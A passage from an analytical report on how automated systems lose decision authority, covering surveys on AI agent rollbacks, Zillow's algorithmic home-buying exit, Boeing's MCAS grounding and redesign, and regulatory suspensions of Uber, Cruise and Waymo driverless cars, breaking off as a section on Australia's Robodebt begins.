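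Britain shows most clearly that surveys of misbehaviour and surveys of withdrawal measure different things. In the Dataiku survey, it was well above average for misbehaving agents, yet 38% of British respondents told Sinch that they had never had a rollback, compared with 24% worldwide. British companies also seem less likely to stop an agent before launch. According to Decision Marketing's *UK data chiefs ‘most trusting and least cautious’ over AI*, 43% of UK data leaders in an earlier Dataiku survey had delayed or blocked an agent in the past year, the lowest share of any country, compared with 58% in the US.

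One explanation is that British companies tolerate more from their agents. Another is that they discover problems late, since 68% of the UK officers in the newer survey said detecting a malicious agent would take more than 24 hours. The surveys questioned different people about different agents, so the pattern could also be an accident of sampling. Jitterbit's *Running Fast to Get to the Middle* (2026), from another software company, gives the UK a project failure rate of 1.2%, which shows how much the result can depend on the definition of failure.

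Frontier Enterprise's *3 in 4 data leaders worry about trust in AI agent deployments* reports that, in the earlier Dataiku survey of more than 800 data leaders, 74% said they would return to processes run by people if AI made errors more than 6% of the time. These leaders were predicting their response to a hypothetical error rate. Sinch's 74% describes past events, and the match between the two figures is a coincidence.

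### Cancelled pilots

Some of the most widely quoted figures on abandoned AI concern projects that had not gone live. Sinch cites a Gartner figure that at least half of generative AI projects end after the proof of concept, but describes it as a finding in one place and a forecast in another. Dataiku reports that 52% of data leaders surveyed had delayed or blocked agents because they could not explain the agents' behaviour, so those agents had no decision authority to take back. *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects over unclear goals, but those projects may not have been live.

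The pilots in the Cequence survey are harder to classify. About 30% of agent pilots had stopped, either indefinitely or for good, and security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of these cases. Some pilots held login credentials and access to live systems, so they may have had real authority. Mascellino reports that many organisations never cleaned up after their stalled pilots and that 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents. A company in that position could record an agent as discontinued while the agent's credentials still worked.

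## Zillow's exit from algorithmic home buying

Zillow, an American property website, left a much fuller record than surveys usually provide of what managers knew when they withdrew a system and what its failure had cost. From 2018 it bought homes directly from their owners, made light repairs and resold them, using software to work out what to pay. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close this business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting home prices. But Zillow's managers had been adding money to the software's offers and had stopped their own experts from correcting its valuations, so it is not clear that the software was at fault.

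### How Zillow Offers set a price

Zillow had published Zestimates, automated estimates of what a home would sell for today, since 2006. It used them mainly to draw visitors to its website, where it made its money by selling leads to estate agents.

*When Strength Turns Into Weakness*, a teaching case for business students (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), explains that a company buying homes to resell has to estimate what each home will be worth when it resells, without knowing when that will be. This is harder than estimating a home's current value, because mortgage rates, repair costs and local demand can all change before the resale, and a longer wait leaves more room for error. Zillow's published error rates didn't measure the accuracy of such forecasts, because they compared each sale price with the Zestimate on the date of sale.

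Even on the easier task, the errors were large for a business with thin margins. In late 2021 the median error was 2% for homes listed for sale and 6.9% for other homes, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. The second figure is probably the relevant one, since many owners who ask for an instant offer have not listed their home. Zillow's revenue per home sold in the third quarter of 2021 was about $387,000, and 6.9% of that is nearly $27,000.

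Even if its software's estimates are unbiased, a company that bases its offers on them will overpay on average, because owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. Suppose the software values half of all homes 7% too high and half 7% too low, and that 15% of owners who get a high offer accept it, compared with 5% of those who get a low one. Three-quarters of the homes the company buys are then overpriced, and it overpays by 3.5% on average.

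Zillow's software originally only gave advice on pricing. The company hired local agents to propose a price and compared it with the software's figure, and a second team at its Seattle headquarters vetted the offers.

Barton became chief executive in February 2019 and set a target of $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years. To meet it, Zillow would have to buy about 15,000 homes a quarter, and it bought only 6,512 in the whole of 2019. Zillow cut back both sets of checks to save money and make offers faster, and in early 2021 it went further with an initiative called Project Ketchup. Gudigantala and Mehrotra report that Zillow began to use the Zestimate as its cash offer for some homes, barred its pricing experts from changing the software's valuations and asked them to stop questioning them. The software now had decision authority over the valuation of individual homes,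 though managers could still adjust offers across all homes.

### From weak offers to 9,680 homes

In the first months of 2021, home prices rose faster than Zillow's models had forecast, so its offers were too low to buy as many homes as it wanted. Zillow raised its offers in the second quarter, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, which cited an unnamed person familiar with the decision. The company called this "offer calibration", and it sometimes added many thousands of dollars to the software's price. Zillow also cut its fee to sellers to 1%, when its largest rival, Opendoor, was charging 5%. Another competitor, Redfin, had started making more cautious offers in March.

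Owners accepted the higher offers in large numbers. The figures below come from Gudigantala and Mehrotra.

| Period | Homes bought | Homes sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 686 | 177 |
| 2019 | 6,512 | 4,313 |
| 2020 | 4,162 | 5,337 |
| April–June 2021 | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| July–September 2021 | 9,680 | 3,032 |

The market was slowing by then. *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) cites a Bank of America analysis in which year-on-year growth in the number of homes sold in the $250,000 to $500,000 price range peaked at 48% in May and then fell to about 3%. Zillow seems to have bought most in this range.

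Zillow also couldn't prepare its homes for resale quickly enough. It hired 2,500 people in nine months but still didn't have enough staff or renovation contractors. When it realised that it was overpaying for homes, it cut renovation budgets, and many contractors put its projects last or left for rivals who paid more. The median time Zillow held a home before selling it rose from about 50 days for sales in March to 84 days for sales in October. Every extra week added interest, tax and insurance costs, and Zillow's loan agreements limited how many homes it could keep for more than six months.

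Zillow's average profit per home sold, a common measure, was positive from late 2020 until the third quarter of 2021, but it didn't show the problem because it left out the thousands of homes Zillow hadn't sold.

In mid-October Zillow told customers and business partners that it would make no new offers until the end of the year, though it would complete purchases already under contract. About two weeks after announcing this suspension, it terminated the programme. At that point it owned some 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy another 8,200.

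### $569 million and $881 million

Zillow Group recorded a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. The combined total is $544 million to $569 million, so the widely reported $569 million is the top of a range, and nearly half of it was a forecast. The $569 million averages just under $32,000 for each of the 18,000 homes Zillow owned or had under contract.

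*Predictive Models Can Lose the Plot*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives a larger figure. It puts Zillow's average loss on its fourth-quarter sales at $25,000 a home, "resulting in a write-down of $881 million". At that average, the total would require about 35,000 homes, nearly twice as many as Zillow owned or had agreed to buy. The article's footnote points to the mistake, citing a Wall Street Journal headline that gives $881 million as the home-buying business's loss for all of 2021.

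Zillow's accounts fit the headline. The company reported pre-tax losses for its Homes segment, which consisted almost entirely of Zillow Offers.

| Period in 2021 | Homes segment loss before tax |
|---|---|
| January–June | $118 million |
| July–September | $422 million |
| October–December (implied) | $342 million |
| Full year | $881 million |

Subtracting the reported nine-month loss of $539 million from the full-year loss of $881 million gives a fourth-quarter loss of $342 million. The third-quarter loss already includes the $304 million write-down. If the further losses came in as expected, they account for most of the fourth-quarter loss and leave roughly $77 million to $102 million for interest, running costs and the closure. Adding the two totals would therefore count the same losses twice.

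Even without the write-down, the segment lost $118 million in the third quarter, as much as in the previous six months. It had already lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020, before any of the 2021 changes, and overpriced homes made its losses much worse.

### Two public reasons in two weeks

Zillow blamed the October pause on shortages of labour and supplies. Its shares fell more than 9% the day after Bloomberg News reported the pause, then recovered. In November, Barton gave a different reason, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" and that further growth would make the company's earnings and balance sheet too volatile. In a letter to employees, he added that Zillow Offers would need to be at least ten times larger to succeed, which could expose Zillow to billions of dollars in losses.

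The October reason was at least partly true. Homes revenue for the third quarter was $1.19 billion, well below the $1.45 billion midpoint of Zillow's forecast, and the company blamed this mainly on limits on how fast it could renovate and resell. The two reasons are also connected, because a company has to predict how many owners will accept its offers to plan how many builders it needs.

The October statement left out the more serious problem, which was pricing. Before it paused purchases, Zillow had already begun listing homes for less than it had paid, so someone at the company knew that prices were an issue. KeyBanc Capital Markets analysts found that two-thirds of the Zillow listings they examined were priced below what Zillow had paid, by an average of 4.5%. Shareholders later sued, alleging that executives had deliberately concealed significant problems, though the managers may not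 yet have known how large the losses would be. Either way, a researcher coding the case in October would have recorded a shortage of builders as the cause, but by November would have recorded a failed forecast.

### The forecasts or the managers?

There is good evidence that Zillow's forecasts were poor. They were too low in early 2021, when prices rose quickly, and by the end of the third quarter Zillow found that it had paid more for homes than it could expect to get back. MIT Sloan Management Review treats this as a case of "algorithmic inertia", in which an organisation uses a model to track a changing environment but still fails to keep up. Kahn suggests that software trained on past prices may have been poor at predicting prices after the pandemic boom.

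The write-down is weaker evidence against the algorithm than it appears. It measures the gap between what Zillow paid, including any money managers had added to the offers, and what it later expected to receive. It averages about $31,000 for each of the 9,680 homes bought that quarter, or roughly 8% of the average sale price. Ordinary random errors in the valuations would not produce a gap that large in one direction, but falling price forecasts or raised offers could.

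Bloomberg Businessweek blames Zillow's managers rather than bad data or faulty code, based on interviews with current and former employees, competitors and business partners. The competitors had an interest in blaming the managers, because they were still asking investors to trust the same kind of software. Gudigantala and Mehrotra conclude instead that the model had real limits, which Zillow's pursuit of growth made far more expensive.

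Their best evidence is that the other companies buying homes this way faced the same market in 2021, and none had losses like Zillow's. That counts against the idea that prices had become impossible to forecast. It doesn't isolate the effect of the managers' decisions, though, because the rivals had more experience and possibly better models, and none was growing nearly as fast.

A local agent might have questioned some of the purchases in Bank of America's sample of more than 300 homes. In Austin, the prices Zillow paid implied an average rise of 27% a year since each home's last sale, while the city's prices had risen by about 6% a year over five years. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the figure for a home last sold in 2020 would cover only the steepest part of the boom. But Zillow was also listing its Austin homes for 7% less than it had paid.

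Zillow barred its experts from changing valuations, which gave the software more power, but its managers also raised offers above the software's price, which took some of that power back. Critics often treat these two decisions as one, though they suggest different lessons. If barring the experts caused the losses, the lesson is to keep human checks. But Zillow might have lost less by following its software more closely if the raised offers were the cause.

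None of the published accounts gives the software's original valuation, Zillow's offer or the eventual resale price for each home. Together, these figures would largely show whether the software's valuations or the managers' additions to them caused the losses. If the homes would have made money at the software's price, the additions were the cause. If they would still have lost money, the valuations were wrong, and the next question would be whether experts had caught similar errors before Project Ketchup.

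On the available evidence, the managers' decisions probably explain more of the loss's size than the weak forecasts do. Zillow bought two and a half times as many homes in the third quarter as in the second, at prices it had deliberately raised, while others were becoming more cautious. The weak forecasts better explain why Zillow closed the business instead of returning to its slower 2018 methods. Barton believed that the business could succeed only at a far larger scale, where even a modest forecasting error would cost billions.

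### What Zillow kept

Zillow kept publishing its automated valuations, called Zestimates. In 2022 it reported a median error of 2.4% for listed homes and 7.49% for others, slightly worse than in late 2021. The Zestimate could no longer commit Zillow's money and was again only information for buyers and sellers. A database that recorded the Zestimate as a single system would show it in continuous use from 2006, but would not show that it gained this authority in 2021 and lost it within the year.

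Zillow could also leave home buying more easily than a company with no other business. Its main segment, which sold advertising and leads to agents, made a pre-tax profit of $130 million in the quarter when the Homes segment lost $422 million.

### Opendoor automates further

Opendoor, which had been buying homes since 2014, had no such business to fall back on. It stayed in the market, but its purchases fell from 14,684 homes in 2024 to 8,241 in 2025, according to Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026). Its net loss for 2025 was $1.3 billion, of which $924 million came from retiring debt early.

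Kaz Nejatian, who became chief executive in September 2025, told investors that the old Opendoor "had kind of lost its way" (Real Estate News, *Opendoor 'lost its way,' but new CEO sees better times ahead*, 2025). Nejatian responded by automating more of the business. *Opendoor Q1 2026* (Online Marketplaces, 2026) describes a plan to refound the company as a software and AI business that would also send more sellers to partner agents. According to Barchart's *OPEN Q3 Deep Dive*, an article for investors, Opendoor now uses AI in assessing homes, underwriting (deciding whether to buy and at what price) and handling transactions, and has cut the number of employees involved in a contract from as many as 11 to one.

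That is roughly the opposite of what Zillow did after its losses, but it doesn't show how much authority the software has. Some of the ten employees may only have handled paperwork, and the one who remains may still approve prices. Opendoor does list its ability to manage its "automated pricing and valuation technology" among the risks to its results.

Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) shows a sharp recovery in purchases. Contribution margin is roughly the share of revenue left after the direct costs of buying, holding and selling homes.

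| Quarter | Bought | Sold | On the market over 120 days | Contribution margin | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | 36% | 4.4% | $29 million |
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 51% | 2.2% | $90 million |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 33% | 1.0% | $1,096 million |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 10% | 4.4% | $173 million |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 9% | 5.8% | $162 million |

Opendoor credits the improvement partly to more accurate pricing. The falling share of homes stuck on the market is consistent with that, but the share would also fall for a while at any company that sold off its old stock and bought thousands of new homes, whatever it paid for them. Opendoor also changed its product. Under "Cash Now, More Later", it risks much less of its own money on each home, so it should lose less on bad valuations even if its software makes just as many.

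In the second quarter of 2026, Opendoor bought 1.9 homes for every one it sold. Zillow's ratio was 1.8 in the second quarter of 2021 and 3.2 in the third, when it took its losses. When Opendoor released its third-quarter results on 5 November 2026, Online Marketplaces reported that net losses had more than doubled as purchases accelerated. The shares fell by nearly 23% the next day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops Nearly 23% After Q3 Filing* (2026). Opendoor had already forecast about $110 million of share-based pay for the quarter, more than its entire net loss a year earlier, so the larger loss doesn't by itself mean that the software overpaid.

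Opendoor has survived, but by June 2026 it had an accumulated deficit of $5.4 billion, about six times what Zillow's home-buying business lost in its final full year. Its survival therefore does not show that Zillow was wrong to leave.

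## Boeing's MCAS and driverless cars: authority limited by regulators

Zillow could switch off its pricing software without asking anyone, but aircraft and driverless cars need a regulator's approval to operate, so a regulator can also stop them and usually has to agree before they return. The best-documented example is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. It contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave pilots new instructions but left the software's authority unchanged. After the second, it grounded the aircraft for 20 months and let it fly again only with much tighter limits on MCAS.

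### What MCAS could do

The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit higher and further forward. In tight turns and close to a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than FAA rules allow. Boeing dealt with this through software called MCAS. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This made the column feel heavier to a pilot pulling back.

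MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It had decision authority because it acted without their approval, although they could override it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel or cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. The two flight computers ran MCAS on alternate flights, and each read the sensor on its own side. A faulty left sensor could therefore trigger MCAS only on flights when the left computer was running it.

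According to the FAA (2020), MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees per command. A full command took just over nine seconds. The 2.5-degree maximum applied at low speed, and commands were smaller at high speed, when the stabiliser has more effect.

Those limits applied to each command, not to their total. If a pilot used the trim switches, MCAS stopped, but releasing them reset it. Five seconds later, if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser again from its current position. A pilot who made a brief correction, which is a natural thing to do, would therefore soon have faced a second command, whereas MCAS would have issued only one if the pilot had never touched the switches.

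### How few commands it took

The 737's trim scale runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17, and one unit is one degree. On Lion Air flight 610, the stabiliser stood at 6.1 units when the crew first raised the flaps. A full MCAS command moved it 2.5 units, so three with little correction between them would have taken it to the nose-down limit.

The pilots' switches also moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. At one point the captain trimmed nose-up for eight seconds and raised the setting from 4.67 to 6.27, or 0.2 units per second. At that rate, a pilot needed about 1.35 seconds of trimming to undo each second of MCAS. If a pilot waited for a full command to finish and then trimmed for t seconds, the stabiliser's position after n rounds would be:

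6.1 − n × (2.5 − 0.2t)

To keep the setting from falling, the pilots would have to hold the trim switch for 12.5 seconds after each command. With one-second taps, the setting would fall to 3.8, then 1.5, and reach the limit during the third command, about 36 seconds after the first began. This is the worst case, because it assumes a speed low enough for full-sized commands. But the pilots would be in trouble well before the limit. The column moves only the elevators (the hinged flaps on the stabiliser), which can't make up for a stabiliser that is too far out of position.

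Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes. The captain trimmed back after each activation, and the recorded trim settings stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the plane needed.

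| Seconds after the next command began | Who or what moved the stabiliser | For how long | Setting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS | 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 8 | First officer | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 15 | MCAS | 3 seconds | 2.9 |
| 17 | First officer | 5 seconds, in two presses | 3.4 |
| 27 | MCAS | 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 36 | First officer | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 43 | MCAS | 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The setting was 5.4 units when the first of these commands began. Over the next 47 seconds, MCAS lowered it by 5.7 units and the first officer raised it by 0.6. By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with up to 103 pounds (47 kg) of force. FAA rules treat 75 pounds as the most a pilot should need to apply, even briefly. All 189 people on board died.

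### After Lion Air: new instructions for pilots

The FAA had the first recorder data by 4 November and issued an emergency directive three days later. It required airlines to add to the flight manual a procedure for unwanted nose-down trim, which ended with pilots cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. The FAA also told Boeing to work on the software, but every MAX kept flying with the original MCAS in the meantime. The directive changed only what pilots were supposed to do when the system failed, so it was neither a rollback nor a repair.

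The FAA thought this would work because the same aircraft had flown to Jakarta the previous evening with the same bad sensor, and that crew had used the cutout switches and landed safely. The FAA took this to mean that "an average crew with no prior awareness" could work out the problem using existing procedures. One flight was weak evidence for that, particularly as the next crew to face the fault had not managed it. Even the crew that succeeded took three minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was wrong, whereas Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about three seconds.

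That analysis had other gaps. Boeing originally intended MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, but later extended the system to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. Boeing tested false activations in a simulator only up to 0.6 degrees. Its pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed a crew would fully correct each command before the next. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of the March 2016 increase until after the Lion Air crash.

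An internal FAA assessment made after the crash estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The assessment became public at a House hearing in December 2019. Its estimate covered decades of flying, mostly by aircraft that Boeing had not yet built, and implied well under one crash in the few months that a software fix was supposed to take. The decision to leave the aircraft in service therefore depended on the fix arriving quickly and on crews coping until it did.

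Neither happened. On 27 November, according to the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that the changes would take "maybe six weeks-ish", but they took almost two years.

The pilots also lacked information about MCAS. Boeing had obtained the FAA's approval in 2016 to leave the system out of the flight crew manual. The stated reason was that pilots did not need the extra information and might find it confusing. After the crash, Boeing's first bulletin to airlines did not mention MCAS, and the FAA removed a reference to it from a draft of the emergency directive. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked for details. The FAA was relying on pilots to recognise the failure, which is easier for someone who knows that the system exists, although a pilot can perhaps follow a checklist without knowing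 which computer is at fault.

### After Ethiopian Airlines: the grounding

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air flight, and killed all 157 people on board. The left sensor's readings went wrong ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off, according to *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary. The engines stayed at take-off power, and the crew eventually could not oppose MCAS with either the column or the trim switches. At one stage they cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as the new procedure required, but could not turn the manual trim wheel far enough. They then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

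On 11 March, the FAA told other countries that it was supporting the investigation, but it did not yet ground the aircraft. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, when it had satellite tracking data that resembled the Lion Air flight's and wreckage showing that the flaps and other settings would have allowed MCAS to activate.

The two crashes are useful to compare because the aircraft, the software and the kind of fault were the same, but the regulator's response was very different. The number of deaths doesn't explain this, since the first crash killed more people. After Lion Air, the FAA could believe that pilots with better instructions would cope, but the Ethiopian Airlines crew had received those instructions and still lost the aircraft. Outside pressure had also grown. By 13 March, China, the European Union and many other countries had grounded the MAX, so the FAA would have been nearly alone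 in keeping it in the air. The FAA gives the link between the two accidents as its reason, but the order of events would also fit a response to outside pressure.

The order grounded all 737 MAX aircraft to stop one piece of software, MCAS. Airlines could not legally switch off MCAS and keep flying, because without it the MAX did not meet the rules on how the control column must feel to pilots.

### The limits the FAA required in 2020

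The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the 2018 directive, which had added procedures to the flight manual. The new directive also required new flight-control software.

| | Original MCAS | MCAS since November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, which the computer compares; if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS shuts down for the rest of the flight |
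| Repetition | A new command five seconds after the pilot released the trim switches, if the reading was still high | One activation, until the reading falls well below the threshold |
| Movement | Up to 2.5 degrees per command, with no limit on the total | Up to 2.5 degrees in total for each activation |
| Backstop | None | MCAS shuts down if the stabiliser has moved so far that the pilots might need more than the column to hold the aircraft level |
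| Alert when the sensors disagree | Worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge | Standard |

On the Lion Air flight, the two sensors differed by 21 degrees, almost four times the new threshold, so the comparison alone would have shut MCAS down. If the comparison had failed, the limit of one activation would have moved the stabiliser from 6.1 units to no lower than 3.6. The captain had recovered from about that setting earlier in the flight.

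MCAS can still act on a single sensor in only one situation, when the aircraft has detected an electrical failure in the other sensor and discarded it. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then give only one command. A bent or badly calibrated sensor, like the one on the Lion Air aircraft, still sends a signal that looks valid, and the comparison between the two sensors is meant to catch this kind of fault.

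These changes narrowed MCAS's authority. It still moves the stabiliser without a pilot's approval, at the same rate, and in normal flight it activates at the same angles as before. But it can no longer act on one doubtful reading or keep acting after the pilots have intervened. The grounding suspended MCAS, and the 2020 decision returned a revised version to service with less authority, much as HMRC did with its child benefit checks.

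Boeing could not have removed MCAS without replacing it. The FAA says that the aircraft needs MCAS or something comparable to meet the rules, and that Boeing did not propose an alternative. But MCAS does not have to stay on throughout every flight. The new software switches it off when the sensors disagree, and the FAA is satisfied that the pilots can then continue and land safely. In tests, the aircraft's basic behaviour in a stall met the requirements with or without MCAS. The FAA therefore treats the system as necessary for approving the aircraft but not for completing a particular flight safely. This is why it could insist on the shutdown, which would not have been an option if the aircraft couldn't fly without MCAS.

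### Were the pilots or the design at fault?

Boeing defended the original design by saying that the pilots were part of it. In the meeting with the American Airlines union, a Boeing official rejected the claim that MCAS depended on a single sensor, saying that "the function and trained pilot" worked together as one system. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, gave a similar answer when House investigators asked whether the facts that emerged after the Lion Air crash had raised serious red flags. Bahrami said they had not, because the flight deck's design relied on pilots intervening.

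This argument has some merit. Better-prepared crews might have survived both flights, and one crew did save an aircraft with the same fault. The Lion Air captain kept control while he held the trim near its normal setting. The first officer did not hold it there, and his training record included several remarks about difficulty handling the aircraft. On the Ethiopian flight, high engine power made the forces on the tail much harder to overcome. Lion Air's maintenance also matters, since engineers fitted the faulty sensor the day before the crash and should have caught the error in the installation test.

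But Boeing had worked hard to minimise the preparation. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. Documents in the House Transportation Committee's report show Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, telling a colleague in 2017 that the company would confront any regulator that tried to require simulator training. When Lion Air considered such training that year, Forkner attributed this to "their own stupidity".

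Two senior Boeing managers told the committee that the company wanted the MAX to handle like older 737s for safety, because a pilot may fly both on the same day and is less likely to make mistakes if they feel the same. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't explain why Boeing kept quiet about the software that made them handle alike. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that pilots need practice with new automation, including its failures, to form an accurate idea of how it works.

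The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) notes that majority-party staff wrote the report, so its choice of emails may be selective. It blames Boeing's engineers and management, and the FAA. The FAA's own review is narrower and leaves out the airlines' maintenance and training.

A pilot can be a good backup for a system that fails rarely, slowly and obviously, but when MCAS failed, the pilots had several other problems to deal with. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The Lion Air crew spent much of the flight looking for and reading the unreliable-airspeed checklist. Boeing had not simulated this combination of problems when it classified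 the hazard.

The FAA settled the argument largely in favour of changing the design. Its new standard required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The standard applied beyond MCAS, so Boeing also had to add a monitor that compares the trim commands from the two flight computers, to deal with a very unlikely computer fault that no one had linked to either crash.

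The FAA also required pilots to complete simulator sessions on MCAS failures before flying the MAX again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). Because the software and the training changed together, the aircraft's later record can't show how much either would have achieved alone. The sensor comparison probably contributed more, since it prevents the dangerous command, while the training helps a crew survive it.

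Later rules have added safeguards without restoring MCAS's old authority. When the European regulator cleared the MAX in January 2021, Boeing had agreed to develop a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other instruments. In December 2022 the US Congress made this compulsory for the whole MAX fleet, together with a way to silence false stall warnings, but gave airlines until three years after the FAA certifies the largest model, the MAX 10. The FAA grounded about 170 MAX 9s in January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. That failure did not involve software, so the grounding was not a rollback of automated authority, but this time the FAA acted after one accident in which nobody died.

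### Uber and Cruise

Uber's self-driving cars also relied on a human backup. In March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whose job was to take over, had been looking at a phone.

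Uber stopped testing in all its cities, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there about a week later. The company closed its Arizona operation in May. Like MCAS, Uber's system came back with tighter limits. When it returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018, each car had two employees on board, emergency braking switched on, and a lower speed limit. The Pittsburgh testing that kept Uber off Chappidi and Singh's list had therefore stopped for nine months. Two years later, Uber sold its entire self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer.

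Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had gone further than Uber and was carrying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The dispute over misrepresentation was about whether Cruise had told officials that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm it hired later found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud.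 The DMV had known about the collision from the start but waited three weeks to suspend the permits, which suggests that the dispute over disclosure mattered at least as much as the collision.

The order still allowed Cruise to test with a safety driver and did not apply outside California. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere. It resumed testing with safety drivers in 2024, first in Phoenix, but never restored its driverless service. In December 2024 General Motors said it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

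By that account, the closure was a budget decision. But the suspension probably made that decision much more likely, because it had taken Cruise out of its main market and set it back more than a year while its competitors grew. General Motors kept developing the technology, moving Cruise's engineers to work on driver assistance in private cars, where a person is responsible for the driving. Zillow similarly kept the Zestimate in a role with less authority.

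### Waymo and the freeways

Suspensions since then have been shorter or more limited. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, paused its driverless cars in April 2025 after a collision in Las Vegas. It updated the software and resumed driverless operation with full authority within about a month.

The largest recent case involves Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet. Its cars repeatedly drove into active construction zones on California's freeways. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways without a person at the wheel, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). According to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), the restriction covers both passenger service and driverless testing, but Waymo can still test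 with trained specialists in the cars.

On 17 November Waymo said that it had stopped freeway rides throughout the US while it evaluated the cars' performance. California had no power to require a national halt. Dnistran's *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban* notes that the state's order applies only within its borders and that rides on city streets continue. In 2023 Cruise also withdrew nationally after a California order. Both companies presumably did so because they would have struggled to explain another accident if they had kept running the same software elsewhere. A count of regulators' orders would therefore understate how much authority regulators remove.

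The DMV withdrew all of Cruise's driverless authority but withdrew Waymo's on only one type of road. Waymo's problem was easier to isolate because the incidents behind the order happened in construction zones on freeways. Cruise's car had made a bad decision after a collision, which could happen on any street. The accusation that Cruise had withheld information would also have made it hard for the DMV to rely on the company's account of where its cars were safe. Two cases are too few to show which of these factors led the DMV to treat the companies differently.

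Waymo had tried to fix its cars before the restriction. It recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and later worked on the software, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Such recalls are usually software updates, which count as repairs. As with MCAS, the regulator restricted the system only after a response that left the system's authority unchanged had failed, but in Waymo's case no deaths preceded the restriction. In early December Waymo still had no date for returning to freeways, according to Faisal's *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (2026).

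## Welfare and fraud systems stopped by courts, audits and public pressure

Unlike Boeing and Cruise, a welfare agency does not need a regulator's permission to use software that calculates benefits or looks for fraud. People harmed by the software have to turn to a court, an ombudsman or the press, which usually takes years. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. During that time, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Government lawyers had warned before the scheme started that its method did not fit the law.

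### How averaging created false debts

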